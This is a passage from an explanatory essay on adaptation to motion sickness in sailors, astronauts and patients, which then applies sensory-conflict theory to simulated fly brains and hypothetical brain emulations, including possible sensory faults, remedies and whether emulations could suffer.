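Changing the activity would provide stronger evidence. If damage to one part of the insula made both burns and seasickness less distressing, while patients could still tell that they were hurt or queasy, a shared mechanism would become much more plausible. But damage from strokes and tumours is rarely confined to so small an area, and could produce the same result by destroying two separate but neighbouring groups of cells.

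## Long exposures and patients: whether the nausea persists

Many seasick people recover within a few days without drugs, even though the ship is still moving. Most of the experiments described so far were too short to show such recovery. The evidence about longer exposures comes from ships, spacecraft, rotating rooms and clinics, where researchers often have little control over who takes part.

### Days at sea, in orbit and in headsets

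Seasickness can improve little over the first two days at sea. *Getting Your Sea Legs* reports that 25 of 33 people on a ship felt seasick on the first day and 22 of 30 on the second, about three-quarters each day. The number with moderate or severe sickness fell from 12 to 7, but three fewer people gave ratings on the second day. If all three were that sick, the number fell only to 10.

Recovery in orbit takes about as long. According to *Cleared for Launch*, space sickness typically clears up within two or three days. *M.I.T./Canadian vestibular experiments on the Spacelab-1 mission* (1986) describes four crew members whose symptoms had subsided by the fourth day. All four took drugs for motion sickness at some point, which reduced their vomiting. But by the fourth day they were moving their heads more vigorously again, so their improvement was not just a result of keeping still.

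People can get used to headsets too. *Nutritional and Behavioral Countermeasures as Medication Approaches to Relieve Motion Sickness* cites an experiment by Palmisano and colleagues in which people used a headset on five consecutive days and had significantly less nausea on the last day. They took the headset off between sessions, so the experiment does not show what would happen to someone who had to stay in the virtual world.

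Sailors and astronauts are a poor sample of the population, because astronauts have passed medical selection and sailors who never adapt may find other work. *Seasickness among Icelandic seamen* found that 88 percent of the men surveyed had been seasick at some time, most of them after a long spell on land or on their first voyage. This fits the idea that people adapt at sea and lose the adaptation ashore, but the survey probably missed anyone who had quit because of seasickness.

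### The rotating rooms at Pensacola

Researchers at the Naval Aerospace Medical Institute in Pensacola, Florida, could set the strength of the mismatch and keep it constant for days. Graybiel (1968), in *Structural Elements in the Concept of Motion Sickness*, describes two rotating rooms there, about 14 and 20 feet across, where people could eat, sleep and work. At a steady speed the occupants hardly noticed the rotation until they tilted their heads, which made the canals signal a turn that was not happening. The table shows how people reacted when the room went straight to its final speed.

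| Turns per minute | Reaction |
|---|---|
| 1 | Trivial symptoms, even in highly susceptible people |
| 1.7 to 3.8 | Fewer symptoms at lower speeds; people of average susceptibility adapted readily |
| 5.4 and 6.4 | Even fairly resistant people struggled until they adapted, but they completed their tasks |
| 10 | Everyone with normal inner ears got sick |

The longest stay at 10 turns a minute lasted about 12 days, and by the end the four young officers who took part had still not regained their earlier fitness. They found the room bearable only because they limited their head movements, which probably also gave them less chance to adapt, so their slow recovery does not show that the sickness would have been permanent. Guedry (1965) also reports on only three 12-day runs at this speed, with nine men in all.

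The Pensacola researchers then tried to prevent the sickness by raising the rotation speed in steps. Two attempts with three steps over about three days failed, and so did one with 40 steps over 40 hours. Nine steps over 16 days succeeded, and drowsiness was probably the only notable symptom that remained. In a later experiment, three men made 1,000 head movements at each speed from 1 to 9 turns a minute and another 500 at 10. This took little more than two days, yet one man had no obvious sickness and the other two had only trivial or slight symptoms.

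The two-day schedule was not much longer than the failed 40-hour one, so the amount of practice probably mattered more than the time. Reason and Graybiel (1969), in *Progressive Adaptation to Coriolis Accelerations Associated with 1-RPM Increments in the Velocity*, studied ten men to work out how to design such a schedule. James Lackner's 2014 review, *Motion sickness*, reports that gradual training can get people used to 25 turns a minute or more.

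### How the brain revises its expectations

Conflict theory explains this recovery as learning. In Oman's observer model, the brain revises Ŝ, its model of the signals that a given movement should produce. The simplest way to represent this is

new expectation = old expectation + r × (signal − old expectation)

where r is the fraction of each error that the brain corrects. Take the earlier example of a faulty headset that draws the scene moving at 24 degrees per second when the wearer turns her head at 20. If r is 0.1, the conflict is 4 degrees per second on the first turn and 3.6 on the second. After 20 turns it has fallen to

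4 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.5 degrees per second

Now suppose the headset draws the scene at 24 degrees per second on half of the turns and at 16 on the other half, in random order. The average is 20, which is what her brain already expects. Every turn still produces an error of about 4 degrees per second, and practice will not remove it. She could learn to cope if a cue, such as a change in the colour of the room, signalled which error was coming.

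A consistent fault should therefore cause less lasting nausea than an unpredictable one, which fits Kinsella's results with changing headset delays. Sailors are a partial counterexample, since they adapt even though no two waves are the same. But a ship tends to roll and pitch at characteristic rates, so a sailor can learn something about its motion, and perhaps also to give less weight to the errors that remain.

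What people learn can be specific to the movement they practise. In one Pensacola experiment, people repeatedly tilted their heads in one direction while the room turned 7.5 times a minute. The illusion of movement and the reflexive eye movements faded for that tilt, but returned almost in full when people tilted their heads in an unpractised direction.

In 1976 Gonshor and Melvill Jones reported on four people who wore left-right reversing prisms for 2 to 27 days. With these prisms, the reflex that turns the eyes opposite to the head makes the image slip more. As the brain adapted, the reflex fell to about a quarter of its normal strength by the end of a week, and it largely reversed in the person who wore the prisms longest. People who put on such prisms often feel sick when they first move around, but the reflex measurements do not show when the nausea stops.

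Some conflicts cause no sickness even at the start. Lackner describes people who walked forwards on a treadmill while the striped drum around them turned the way their surroundings would seem to move if they were walking backwards. Some felt that they were stepping backwards, and others felt that their forward steps were pushing them backwards, but none became sick. Their brains seem to have reinterpreted the movement to match the scene, but nobody has explained why this happens for some conflicts and not others.

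### Whether people have to move to adapt

Richard Held's work with prism glasses suggested that people adapt only if they move actively. Lackner argues that those experiments did not control for attention, and that the difference between active and passive movement mostly disappears when both groups attend to the task equally. His group seated two people side by side on a rotating device. One turned a handle to control it, while the other rested a hand on a linked handle, which gave a fraction of a second's warning of each movement. They were equally susceptible to motion sickness. Anticipating the movement seems to have mattered more than controlling it, although this experiment measured sickness and not how fast people adapted.

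Movement can still help because it exposes the brain to errors it can learn from. Graybiel notes that after the room stopped, keeping the head still tended to prevent people from readjusting, while moving it helped them readjust faster. But the same movements can make people sick. *The Neurovestibular Challenges of Astronauts and Balance Patients* recommends slower head movements, which cause milder sensations and encourage adaptation.

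*Multiple field tests on landing day* (Rosenberg, Reschke and colleagues, 2022) compared 18 crew members who did demanding movement tests within hours of returning from about six months in space with 11 who did not. The tests temporarily made motion sickness worse, but the researchers suggest that early activity may help people regain their balance, which is a different outcome from getting over nausea.

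Patients who suddenly lose the signal from one inner ear have no choice but to adapt. In vestibular neuritis, violent spinning, nausea and vomiting usually dominate the first day or two, and the nausea generally eases within days. In the main part of vestibular compensation, cells in the vestibular nuclei on the damaged side regain some activity of their own, which reduces the false signal of turning even if the nerve never recovers. Unsteadiness takes longer to improve, and fast head movements may keep blurring the patient's vision.

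Doctors usually encourage these patients to start moving early and to stop taking sedating anti-nausea drugs after the first few days, because the drugs may slow compensation and so prolong the symptoms they relieve at first. Scopolamine may similarly delay adaptation to motion, according to *Nutritional and Behavioral Countermeasures as Medication Approaches to Relieve Motion Sickness*.

The cerebellum also seems to be necessary for some of this learning. In 1976 David Robinson found that cats could no longer adjust their eye reflex to reversing prisms after he removed the parts of the cerebellum that deal with balance. People with cerebellar damage often have trouble learning to throw accurately while wearing prisms. Neither finding is about nausea. Some animals with damage to the nodulus and uvula became immune to motion sickness, so we can't assume that someone who couldn't adapt would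 stay nauseated. The same damage might prevent the brain from detecting the conflict.

### Shortening velocity storage

Adaptation may also work by shortening velocity storage, the process that prolongs the brain's estimate of a rotation. Suppose that a chair has been turning steadily in the dark at 60 degrees per second and suddenly stops. The canals now signal a turn in the opposite direction, and the false sense of turning fades roughly as

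felt speed = 60 × e^(−t/T)

where t is the time in seconds since the chair stopped and T is the time constant. If T is 16 seconds, the rider still feels a turn of about 32 degrees per second after 10 seconds. If adaptation reduces T to 8 seconds, this falls to about 17. The total false turn is 60 × T, so it falls from 960 degrees to 480.

Lackner reports that training that increases resistance to motion sickness shortens this time constant, which fits the head-movement tests by Dai and colleagues. But with a shorter time constant, a person in a long, steady turn will lose track of the real rotation sooner.

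Laboratories disagree about whether velocity storage explains why some people are more susceptible than others. *Motion sickness diagnostic criteria* suggests that the conflicting results may reflect how used to the motion people already were. In *A Preliminary Study*, the susceptible group's time constants were on average 3.1 seconds shorter during one slow rotation, although the velocity-storage explanation predicts longer ones. The researchers had included that rotation only as a baseline and expected no difference. It was everyone's first rotation, and more people in the susceptible group had reported anxiety beforehand, which may have suppressed their eye movements. Even where training shortens the time constant and reduces sickness, the shorter time constant might not be the cause of the reduction.

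### Returning to normal surroundings

Once a brain has adapted to unusual signals, normal ones can cause a conflict. The woman who has learned to expect a scene moving at 24 degrees per second will find the real world moving too slowly when she takes off the headset. *Trends in sensorimotor research and countermeasures for exploration-class space flights* gives a similar account of astronauts. In orbit, the brain usually learns within about three days to stop expecting the otoliths' constant signal of gravity. Back on Earth, the astronaut has to learn to expect it again.

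If most of this learning happens in the first few days, a longer mission should not cause much more sickness on return. *Effects of short-duration spaceflight on the execution of critical mission tasks* did find similar levels of motion sickness after short and long missions, although balance and walking were worse after long ones. The comparison is rough because the groups had trained differently and two of the short-mission astronauts had previously made long flights.

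Researchers can imitate this return to Earth with a centrifuge. *Reducing motion sickness during simulated astronaut post-spaceflight water landings using anticipatory cues* describes people who spent 56 minutes at twice normal gravity. Tilting the head after such a ride can cause vertigo and nausea, and recovery is slower after a longer or stronger exposure. The effect of exposure time may level off after a few days, which would explain why the length of a mission seems to matter less.

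Nausea and unsteadiness do not always return together. The Pensacola men who had adapted in steps were very unsteady when the room stopped but had little or no motion sickness. In another experiment there, four people lived in a room turning 4 times a minute, spending part of the time lying down and part upright. Air bearings supported them while they were horizontal, so they could carry out tasks and even "walk" in that position. Their protection from motion sickness carried over when they changed position, but people who had adapted lying down still had trouble balancing when they stood up, so someone can adapt enough to stop feeling sick before relearning how to stand.

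The protection can last after the exposure ends. According to *Back to the future*, Skylab astronauts were still less susceptible to sickness from head tilts in a rotating chair several weeks after they came home than they had been before the flight. Four days after the Spacelab-1 mission, the crew could move their heads without symptoms during weightless periods on an aircraft, but a year later they no longer could.

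### When sickness persists or gets worse

Some people do not improve with repeated exposure. The Bárány Society calls this motion sickness disorder if similar motion has made someone sick at least five times, the sickness has not eased significantly, and the person avoids the motion, dreads it or changes their behaviour because of it. Nausea is often the main complaint, but a person can qualify with headaches or dizziness instead. The susceptibility persists, but the symptoms usually come in episodes with recovery in between, as with a commuter who gets carsick every morning. Koch and colleagues state that symptoms generally disappear within 24 hours of the motion stopping.

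Lackner reports that most people adapt to repeated motion but that some become sick sooner each time. His group estimates that people differ about tenfold in how sensitive they are and tenfold in how fast they adapt, but a hundredfold in how long their symptoms take to fade. A simple sum shows why the last difference matters. Suppose that each minute of motion adds one unit of discomfort, which then decays exponentially, and that the person does not adapt. Just after each addition, the discomfort eventually levels off at

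1 / (1 − e^(−1/D))

where D is the decay time constant in minutes. If D is 1, the discomfort levels off at about 1.6 units. If D is 100, it levels off at about 100 units, although the motion and the person's sensitivity to it are the same. A brief break would help the first person a great deal and the second hardly at all.

Learning can also make sickness worse. A passenger who has been ill on previous flights may feel sick on boarding, before the aircraft moves, because they have come to associate the sight and smell of the cabin with nausea. This may happen even if their brain has also learned to predict the motion better.

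Another kind of worsening happens within hours. Golding, Alund and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitisation of Visually Induced Motion Sickness by Prior Provocative Physical Motion*, showed 50 people a rotating, wobbling panorama of London. Half of them then tilted their heads on a turntable that sped up in steps, while the other half made the same movements without the rotation. Each exposure ended after 10 minutes or when the person felt moderate nausea. The participants watched the panorama again either 15 minutes or two hours later, when they felt they had recovered.

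The average symptom score was 10.8 on the first viewing. On the second, it was 15.1 in people who had been on the rotating turntable and 8.3 in the control group. The turntable group became mildly nauseated after an average of 5.6 minutes on the second viewing, compared with 7.6 on the first, while the control group lasted slightly longer than before. Waiting two hours instead of 15 minutes made no significant difference.

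Oman's model can explain the result at 15 minutes but not the one at two hours. If the slow filter had built up fully, with its time constant of 10 minutes, the fraction left after a rest of t minutes would be

(1 + t/10) × e^(−t/10)

The effect of the first motion is 56 percent after 15 minutes and less than 0.01 percent after two hours. Golding and colleagues think that the nucleus of the solitary tract, where signals from the inner ear, gut and blood converge, may store this effect without the person's awareness and add the effect of the second motion to it. At Pensacola, people who vomited remained unusually susceptible for the rest of the day, which suggests that the effect can last longer than two hours.

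Some people seemed to become newly vulnerable. Of the 14 people in the turntable group who felt no nausea on the first viewing, six felt it on the second, compared with two of 13 in the control group. Golding and colleagues report this difference as highly significant, but their test treats the control group's rate as known exactly. Fisher's exact test, which allows for chance in both groups, gives p ≈ 0.21. The average scores give much stronger evidence of sensitisation.

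An earlier experiment by Golding and Stott suggests that the effect reverses by the next day. People who repeated the same head movements on a rotating chair were more sensitive after two hours but less sensitive after 24. A second session on the same day could therefore make someone sicker, while a session the next day might help them adapt. In continuous exposure, sensitization and adaptation would overlap, and these experiments do not show which would be stronger.

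### Lasting dizziness after the motion stops

Sailors often feel as if the ground is rocking for a while after they come ashore. In the Icelandic survey, 86 percent had experienced this sensation, called mal de débarquement. Mal de débarquement syndrome is much rarer. According to *Motion sickness diagnostic criteria*, it begins only after the motion has ended and lasts at least 48 hours. It can continue for months or years.

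The main complaint is a feeling of rocking, swaying or bobbing, and many patients have little or no nausea. The sensation often eases when they ride in a car, which usually makes motion sickness worse. One explanation is that the brain adapted to the ship and has not readjusted to land. In 2014 Mingjia Dai, Bernard Cohen and colleagues tried to reverse this by rolling patients' heads from side to side at the speed of their rocking sensation while they watched moving stripes. Seventeen of the 24 patients improved substantially or recovered, on average for about a year. But the study had no comparison group, so some patients might have improved anyway or responded to the attention.

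Persistent postural-perceptual dizziness also involves lasting dizziness more than lasting nausea. Doctors diagnose it when someone has felt dizzy or unsteady on most days for at least three months and feels worse when standing, moving or looking at busy scenes. It often begins with vestibular neuritis, a panic attack or another condition that upsets balance, and continues after the original problem has improved. Researchers suspect these patients keep relying heavily on vision and monitoring their balance too closely, as they did when ill. Some patients also feel nauseated, but nausea is not part of the diagnosis.

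These two conditions suggest that a brain can keep responding to unusual motion after the motion has stopped. They are weak evidence that nausea would persist too. Most descriptions come from specialist clinics, which rarely see people whose symptoms cleared up within a week, so we can't use them to estimate what proportion of people fail to recover.

### Persistent nausea without sensory conflict

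In area postrema syndrome, nausea is a main complaint and can last for weeks, even though the signals about motion are normal. The syndrome usually occurs in neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder, a disease in which the immune system attacks parts of the nervous system. In most patients, antibodies target aquaporin-4, a water channel abundant in the area postrema, where the weak barrier between blood and brain lets the antibodies enter more easily.

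Patients have nausea, vomiting or hiccups that doctors can't otherwise explain. Ordinary anti-nausea drugs often don't help, but steroids and other treatments that suppress the immune attack usually do. The inflammation can spread to the neighbouring nucleus of the solitary tract, so the area postrema may not cause all the symptoms by itself. The syndrome is compatible with experiments in which animals still got motion sick after losing the area postrema, because inflamed tissue can send abnormal signals that missing tissue cannot. This kind of nausea comes from inflammation rather than a faulty prediction about motion, so practising head movements would not treat its cause.

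## Simulated brains in simulated bodies, and what the evidence implies for them

Nobody has run a faithful emulation of a whole mammalian brain, so nobody has tested whether one would become nauseated. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain in 2025 was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. It contains none of the brainstem circuits for balance or vomiting. The most complete simulated brains that control legs are those of fruit flies. The fruit fly projects show how engineers choose which senses to give a simulated brain, and how many they leave out.

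### A fly that walks, grooms and eats

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world activate chosen sensory neurons.
2. A model of the fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, responds.
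3. A handful of neurons that carry commands out of the brain set the body's speed and direction, or start grooming or feeding.
4. The body, which has 87 joints and obeys simulated physics, moves and so changes what the senses detect.

The brain model comes from earlier work by Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, and colleagues. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses the total, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. The effect of one neuron on another is

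strength = constant × sign × number of synapses

where the sign is positive for connections that excite and negative for those that inhibit. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that Shiu and colleagues used the same constant for the whole brain and found it by trial and error. Nothing in this formula changes with experience. Eon describes plasticity, learning and hormonal changes as "largely missing" from its fly.

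The simulated fly can taste with its legs and mouthparts. It also has a sense of touch in its antennae, but the software makes it groom by activating the neurons that real dust would stimulate. The software calculates what the eyes would see and passes this to the brain, but Eon calls the visual signals "decorative" because they hardly affect behaviour. Eon describes no input to the brain from the legs' position sensors or from the halteres, the small vibrating organs behind a fly's wings that detect rotation.

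The brain steers the body through separate controllers, which were trained to imitate real flies and produce the steps. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon uses only a few of them and chose by hand how strongly each affects movement. Conflict theory gives little reason to expect motion sickness in the simulated fly, since it has no balance signals to conflict with what it sees.

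### Flies that play video games

On 3 September 2026 the Janelia Research Campus, Google and other research groups released the first complete connectome, or wiring map, of a male fly's central nervous system. It covers 166,700 neurons in the brain and the ventral nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord. Two days later Evan Smith, a graduate student, showed a simulated fly, based on this map, flying in the video game *Minecraft*. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026) points out that someone has to translate the game's light, glass blocks and distances into activity in the fly's visual neurons. One commenter felt sorry for a simulated fly that could not smell anything.

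Within two weeks, other people had the digital fly playing *Doom* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*, parking cars and slicing kebabs, according to 虎嗅网's *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026). Mineault looked for the demonstrations' source code and found that most of those he could check lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The *Beat Saber* fly made little use of what it saw. Its creator had overtrained it on one song, and it could not play others. Some projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, and that program could have learned the task with almost any network underneath.

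The demonstration closest to motion sickness is a hobby project called *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026). A webcam acts as the fly's eyes, and the simulated leg neurons drive a small walking machine. Its gyroscope feeds the haltere neurons, and its motor speeds feed the neurons that sense leg position. Two of the other game-playing flies lack this feedback. The project takes its neuron settings from Shiu's model, so its connections are probably fixed too.

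Its vision is partly artificial. In a real fly, the first cells in the visual pathway send smoothly varying signals instead of spikes, and the signal died out when the model treated them as spiking neurons. The software therefore measures movement in the webcam image and stimulates the fly's motion-detecting cells directly. Another fault is that any strong enough stimulus sets off about 410 cells in regions for smell and memory, which then fire 400 times a second and never stop, because the simulated neurons cannot tire.

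This fly could receive conflicting signals about motion. If the webcam sits on a desk while the machine turns, the halteres' neurons signal a turn while the eyes signal a still room, a conflict like the one a person has when reading in a car. The simulation can also be too slow. On an ordinary processor, the program took about 85 milliseconds to simulate 20 milliseconds of brain activity, so the world in front of the webcam went by about four times too fast for the simulated brain. But nobody has reported anything like nausea in this fly or in any of the others, and it is unclear whether living flies get motion sick.

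Researchers at Janelia are building a more realistic connection between a virtual fly's brain and body. They have linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other receptors to the matching sensory neurons (许, 2026, *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*). When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity similar to that in living flies. This is a better test than watching whether the fly walks well, because it compares the neural activity itself.

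### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington showed that realistic walking in a virtual body can be misleading. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected a virtual fly body to a network based on the 302 neurons of *C. elegans*, a worm with no legs. They left the worm network fixed and rewarded successful movements to train extra artificial networks that translated between it and the body. The combined system learned to walk convincingly.

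The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the study came out two weeks after Eon announced it had "uploaded" a fly. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, told the magazine that any random network might walk if connected to the same body in this way. Shiu agreed that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly". He also co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, and Zanichelli and colleagues disclose that he owns shares in Eon.

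Reviewers of the sphinx study objected that it lacked a comparison with a random or shuffled network. A worm crawls by bending its body rhythmically, so its wiring may have supplied a rhythm that was useful for walking, and might do worse at a task such as navigating by sight. Even so, the fly body walked while its senses were feeding the neurons of a different animal. Good walking in a virtual mouse therefore doesn't show that its balance signals reach the right cells. The trained parts may have learned to compensate for errors that the brain itself would still detect.

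### How closely the body has to match

Zanichelli and colleagues describe two views on how closely an emulation's body must match the original. The first is that it should be a close copy, because people's reflexes and skills depend on the length and weight of their limbs, and their moods and drives depend on hormones. The second is that a generic body would be enough. People remain themselves after losing a limb or receiving a cochlear implant, so an emulated brain should also cope with an unfamiliar body if it can adapt.

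An emulated brain would probably need long-term synaptic plasticity to adapt to sensory conflict, since sailors and astronauts take days to adapt. The simplest simulated synapses have a fixed strength. More elaborate ones weaken or strengthen with use but recover within seconds. Only models of long-term plasticity make lasting changes, for example by strengthening a connection when one neuron fires just before the next and weakening it when the order is reversed.

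Yet Zanichelli and colleagues leave long-term plasticity out of both designs they use to estimate how much computing power a human emulation would need. They note that such emulations could not form new memories. The human emulations that require the least computing power might therefore be able to get motion sick but unable to adapt to it.

### Whether a simulation could feel sick

Some people were uneasy about the game-playing flies. Mineault mentions a Reddit user who suggested that the virtual fly was being tortured, and answers that virtual fly brains are not conscious. 虎嗅网 also states that the digital fly has no feelings. Both claims are about present models, which leave out most of what real neurons do. It would be harder to judge whether a faithful emulation of a mammal was conscious or had feelings.

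In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), the philosopher Anders Sandberg proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. BioEdge quotes his advice to assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system". Under this principle, an emulated mouse in a lurching virtual cage deserves the same concern as a real mouse in a spinning cage.

Sandberg allows for contrary evidence. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, he suggests that an emulation whose electrical activity looks nothing like the real animal's is probably not close to the original. He adds that activity like an epileptic seizure would also suggest a lack of consciousness, though he finds that case more worrying. The 410 cells that never stop firing in the webcam fly are roughly this kind of fault.

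Others think that no digital emulation could feel anything. The philosopher David Pearce's conjecture about consciousness implies that digital sentience, beyond a trivial kind, is impossible, though he admits that the conjecture is highly speculative. The disagreement is largely about whether feelings depend on the pattern of causes and effects in a brain or on what the brain is made of. A faithful emulation of a seasick sailor would feel seasick if the pattern is enough, but if the material matters, it might retch and complain without feeling ill.

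In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says he hopes we could learn something by asking a human emulation whether it is conscious and in pain. But a faithful emulation would give much the same answers as the original person whichever side is right, so its answers alone could not settle the dispute. Some ways of preventing nausea would take little effort, so it seems sensible to use them before the dispute is settled.

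### Four faults in the simulated senses

Even if an emulated person or mouse can feel whatever the original could, we can only predict its nausea by inference from living people and animals, because no such emulation exists to observe.

A simple model of the two vestibular nerves helps to compare the possible faults. Take 90 spikes a second as a round figure for each nerve's resting rate, and suppose that a turn to the left at ω degrees per second speeds up the left nerve and slows down the right one:

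left = 90 + 0.5ω

right = 90 − 0.5ω

sensed turn = left − right = ω

The table compares an emulation that keeps its head still with one that turns its head left at 40 degrees per second and expects to sense exactly that. All figures are in degrees per second, and a positive result means a turn to the left.

| Vestibular nerves | Sensed when still | Sensed when turning | Error when still | Error when turning |
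|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 40 left | 0 | 0 |
| Both silent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Left one silent | 90 right | 70 right | 90 | 110 |
| Both frozen at rest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Both frozen during a left turn at 40 | 40 left | 40 left | 40 | 0 |

A real brain does more than subtract one nerve's signal from the other's, so the sizes are only illustrative. But some faults cause an error all the time, while others cause one only when the head moves.

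If the inner-ear signals are silent on both sides, the closest human case is someone who suddenly loses function in both inner ears, for instance because the antibiotic gentamicin damaged them. Such patients typically complain more of unsteadiness and a jumping view than of spinning, which fits the zero in the table. An emulation might feel sick at first when it moved its head. If its synapses could change, the nausea should fade as it stopped expecting the missing signals, and it might end up as resistant as the deaf men who sailed through the North Atlantic storm.

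If an emulation's synapses were fixed, every head movement would keep producing the same error, although keeping still would help. We don't know whether those men were immune because their brains had relearned what to expect or because motion sickness needs some vestibular input to start. If it needs that input, an emulation without it would be protected from the beginning, even if it could not learn.

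**Silent on one side.** This fault resembles vestibular neuritis and would probably be the worst of the four, because the false sense of turning continues even when the head is still. An emulation could recover as patients do only if both its synapses and its neurons' resting activity could change. Otherwise the false sense of turning would continue indefinitely in every position. If an engineer could not repair the silent nerve, it might be better to silence the other one too, since this reduces the error at rest from 90 to zero in the table.

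If both vestibular nerves are frozen at their resting rate, the brain always receives the signal for a still head. This is similar to moving through a virtual world with a joystick, except that a joystick user's inner ears still respond when they nod. The errors are the same as with two silent nerves, but they may be harder for the brain to ignore. The brain gives more weight to signals with less noise, and a frozen signal has none, so an emulation might give it more weight than the signal from a real nerve, at least until it learned otherwise.

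Frozen otoliths would also mislead the brain about gravity. If the signal stays at its upright value when the emulation tips its head forward by 30 degrees, the difference between the sensed and expected verticals is

d = 2 × 9.81 × sin 15° ≈ 5.1 metres per second squared

In the model by Bos and Bles, a conflict about a tenth as large as this eventually makes 42.5 percent of people vomit. The conflict would soon shrink as feedback pulls the expected vertical towards the sensed one, but each new nod would make it large again.

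If an engineer saved the signals in the middle of a turn and never updated them, the brain would sense a turn that never ended. No natural motion does this to a person, because the canals' signal fades during a steady turn. The nearest equivalent is probably a long, steady electric current behind the ears, which can cause nausea. A brain with changeable synapses could learn to subtract the false turn because it is constant. With fixed synapses, the sensation might last as long as the false turn caused by a single silent nerve.

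If an emulation's vision is delayed but its vestibular signals are correct, the closest human case is someone wearing a slow headset. The mismatch appears only when the head or body moves. In a loop like Eon's, what the brain receives can be up to 15 milliseconds old, which puts the scene up to 1.5 degrees out of place when the head turns at 100 degrees per second. People often tolerate delays of this size. A longer but constant delay should cause nausea. This should fade with practice if the synapses can change, and return with each spell of head movement if they can't. A delay that varied with how busy the computer was would be harder to adapt to.

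### The wrong chemicals in the blood

An emulation with perfect balance signals might still feel sick if its simulated blood was wrong. The area postrema responds to hormones and toxins in the blood, so the software has to supply a value for each. The effect of setting them all to zero is hard to predict, because it would remove signals that suppress nausea, as the gut hormone GIP does in mice, along with those that cause it.

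A value stuck too high would be more obviously harmful. The emulation might resemble someone on an excessive dose of semaglutide. Its nausea might persist even if its synapses could change, just as patients with area postrema syndrome can be ill for weeks.

This cause should be easy to distinguish from most sensory conflicts. Nausea caused by the blood would continue with the eyes closed and the head still, conditions in which a delayed picture or two silent nerves would cause no error. One silent nerve could also cause nausea at rest, but it would bring a sense of turning and make the eyes drift and flick back. The engineer could restore normal hormone values and see whether the nausea stopped.

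None of this would happen by itself in a model as simple as Eon's, because its neurons have no hormone receptors. Someone would have to set the firing rate of cells in the area postrema, and could get it wrong.

### Three kinds of virtual painkiller

Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers that would work better than real ones, because an engineer could "literally leave out the signals that would correspond to pain". Ars Technica's reporter says this assumes pain is an animal's only source of suffering. Leaving out pain signals would not prevent nausea, for example.

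Leaving out the signals from damage-sensing nerves should do almost nothing to reduce nausea caused by any of the four faults or by wrong blood chemistry. None of these causes acts through those nerves, and people with familial dysautonomia have bouts of nausea although they feel little pain.

Simulating an opioid could make the nausea worse. The opioid remifentanil nauseated most of the healthy men who received it once someone moved their heads, perhaps by weakening the signal from the semicircular canals. If that explanation is right, the drug should cause less nausea in an emulation whose vestibular nerves are both silent, because there is no signal to weaken. It could still cause some by acting on the area postrema. In an emulation with one silent nerve, an opioid that reduced the signal from the other side might weaken the false sense of turning, but nobody has tested this in patients.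 Large doses might suppress retching, as they do in several animal species, without relieving the nausea.

Blocking unpleasantness itself is the only one of the three that might relieve nausea from every cause. It would do so if pain and nausea become unpleasant through the same cells, which nobody has yet shown. Even if it worked, the emulation would still feel that it was turning when it wasn't, fall over and perhaps retch. The emulation might also stop avoiding things that harm it. If the block worked only for pain, the engineer would also lose the signs of pain that warn when something is wrong.

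### Remedies and what they cost

The best remedy is to give the brain the signals it expects. Software that simulates the body's physics already calculates how the head turns and accelerates, so adding inner ears would take little extra computing. Done well, this makes the emulation more faithful. But the brain expects signals from its own inner ears, and a scan of the brain alone may not show how sensitive they were. An engineer could adjust the simulated ears to minimize the mismatch between expected and received signals during ordinary head movements.

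It would be a mistake for the software to read the brain's prediction and feed it straight back as the sensory signal. The conflict between the two would always be zero, so the emulation should not get motion sick, but it also could not feel a push or notice that it was falling. Its sense of where it was would drift from the truth, because the brain uses that conflict to correct itself.

Gradual exposure would work only in an emulation with long-term plasticity. In the rotating room at Pensacola, raising the speed in nine steps over 16 days prevented most of the sickness. An emulation running at 100 times normal speed would get through 16 days in under four hours of real time, although it would still experience all 16. Engineers could then save the adapted brain and start every later copy from it. But that brain would no longer match the original person's. It would have adapted to the faulty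 body and might feel sick in a correct one.

Silencing nausea neurons would require no learning, but the candidates found in mice have other functions. When researchers silenced the CCK cells in the vestibular nuclei, mice became immobile after a spin, and some of the CGRP cells in the parabrachial nucleus respond to food. Nobody has established which human cells have the same functions. Like tradipitant, silencing only the vomiting circuits might leave the nausea. Silencing any group of cells also means that the model no longer emulates that part of the original brain.

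Pausing the run would stop any suffering for as long as the pause lasted. But a pause is not a rest. In Oman's model, nausea fades because accumulated conflict drains away with time, and no time passes for a paused brain. It would resume exactly as sick as it was. To recover, it would have to keep running with matched signals. After an hour of this, the slow filter, with its time constant of 10 minutes, would retain

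(1 + 60/10) × e^(−60/10) ≈ 0.02

or about 2 percent of the original effect. Some people remain sensitised for longer than the filter predicts, so an emulation might need to rest until the next day before trying again.

Restoring a backup made before the exposure would remove the nausea at once, but it would also erase every memory formed since the backup. Sandberg points out that emulations can go through such partial deaths, which confuse many ethical systems. He also argues that we would have a duty to care for emulations damaged by flawed brain scans. An emulation that could never adapt to any available body might be one of these, and leaving it paused forever would not obviously count as care.

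### Detecting nausea without a report

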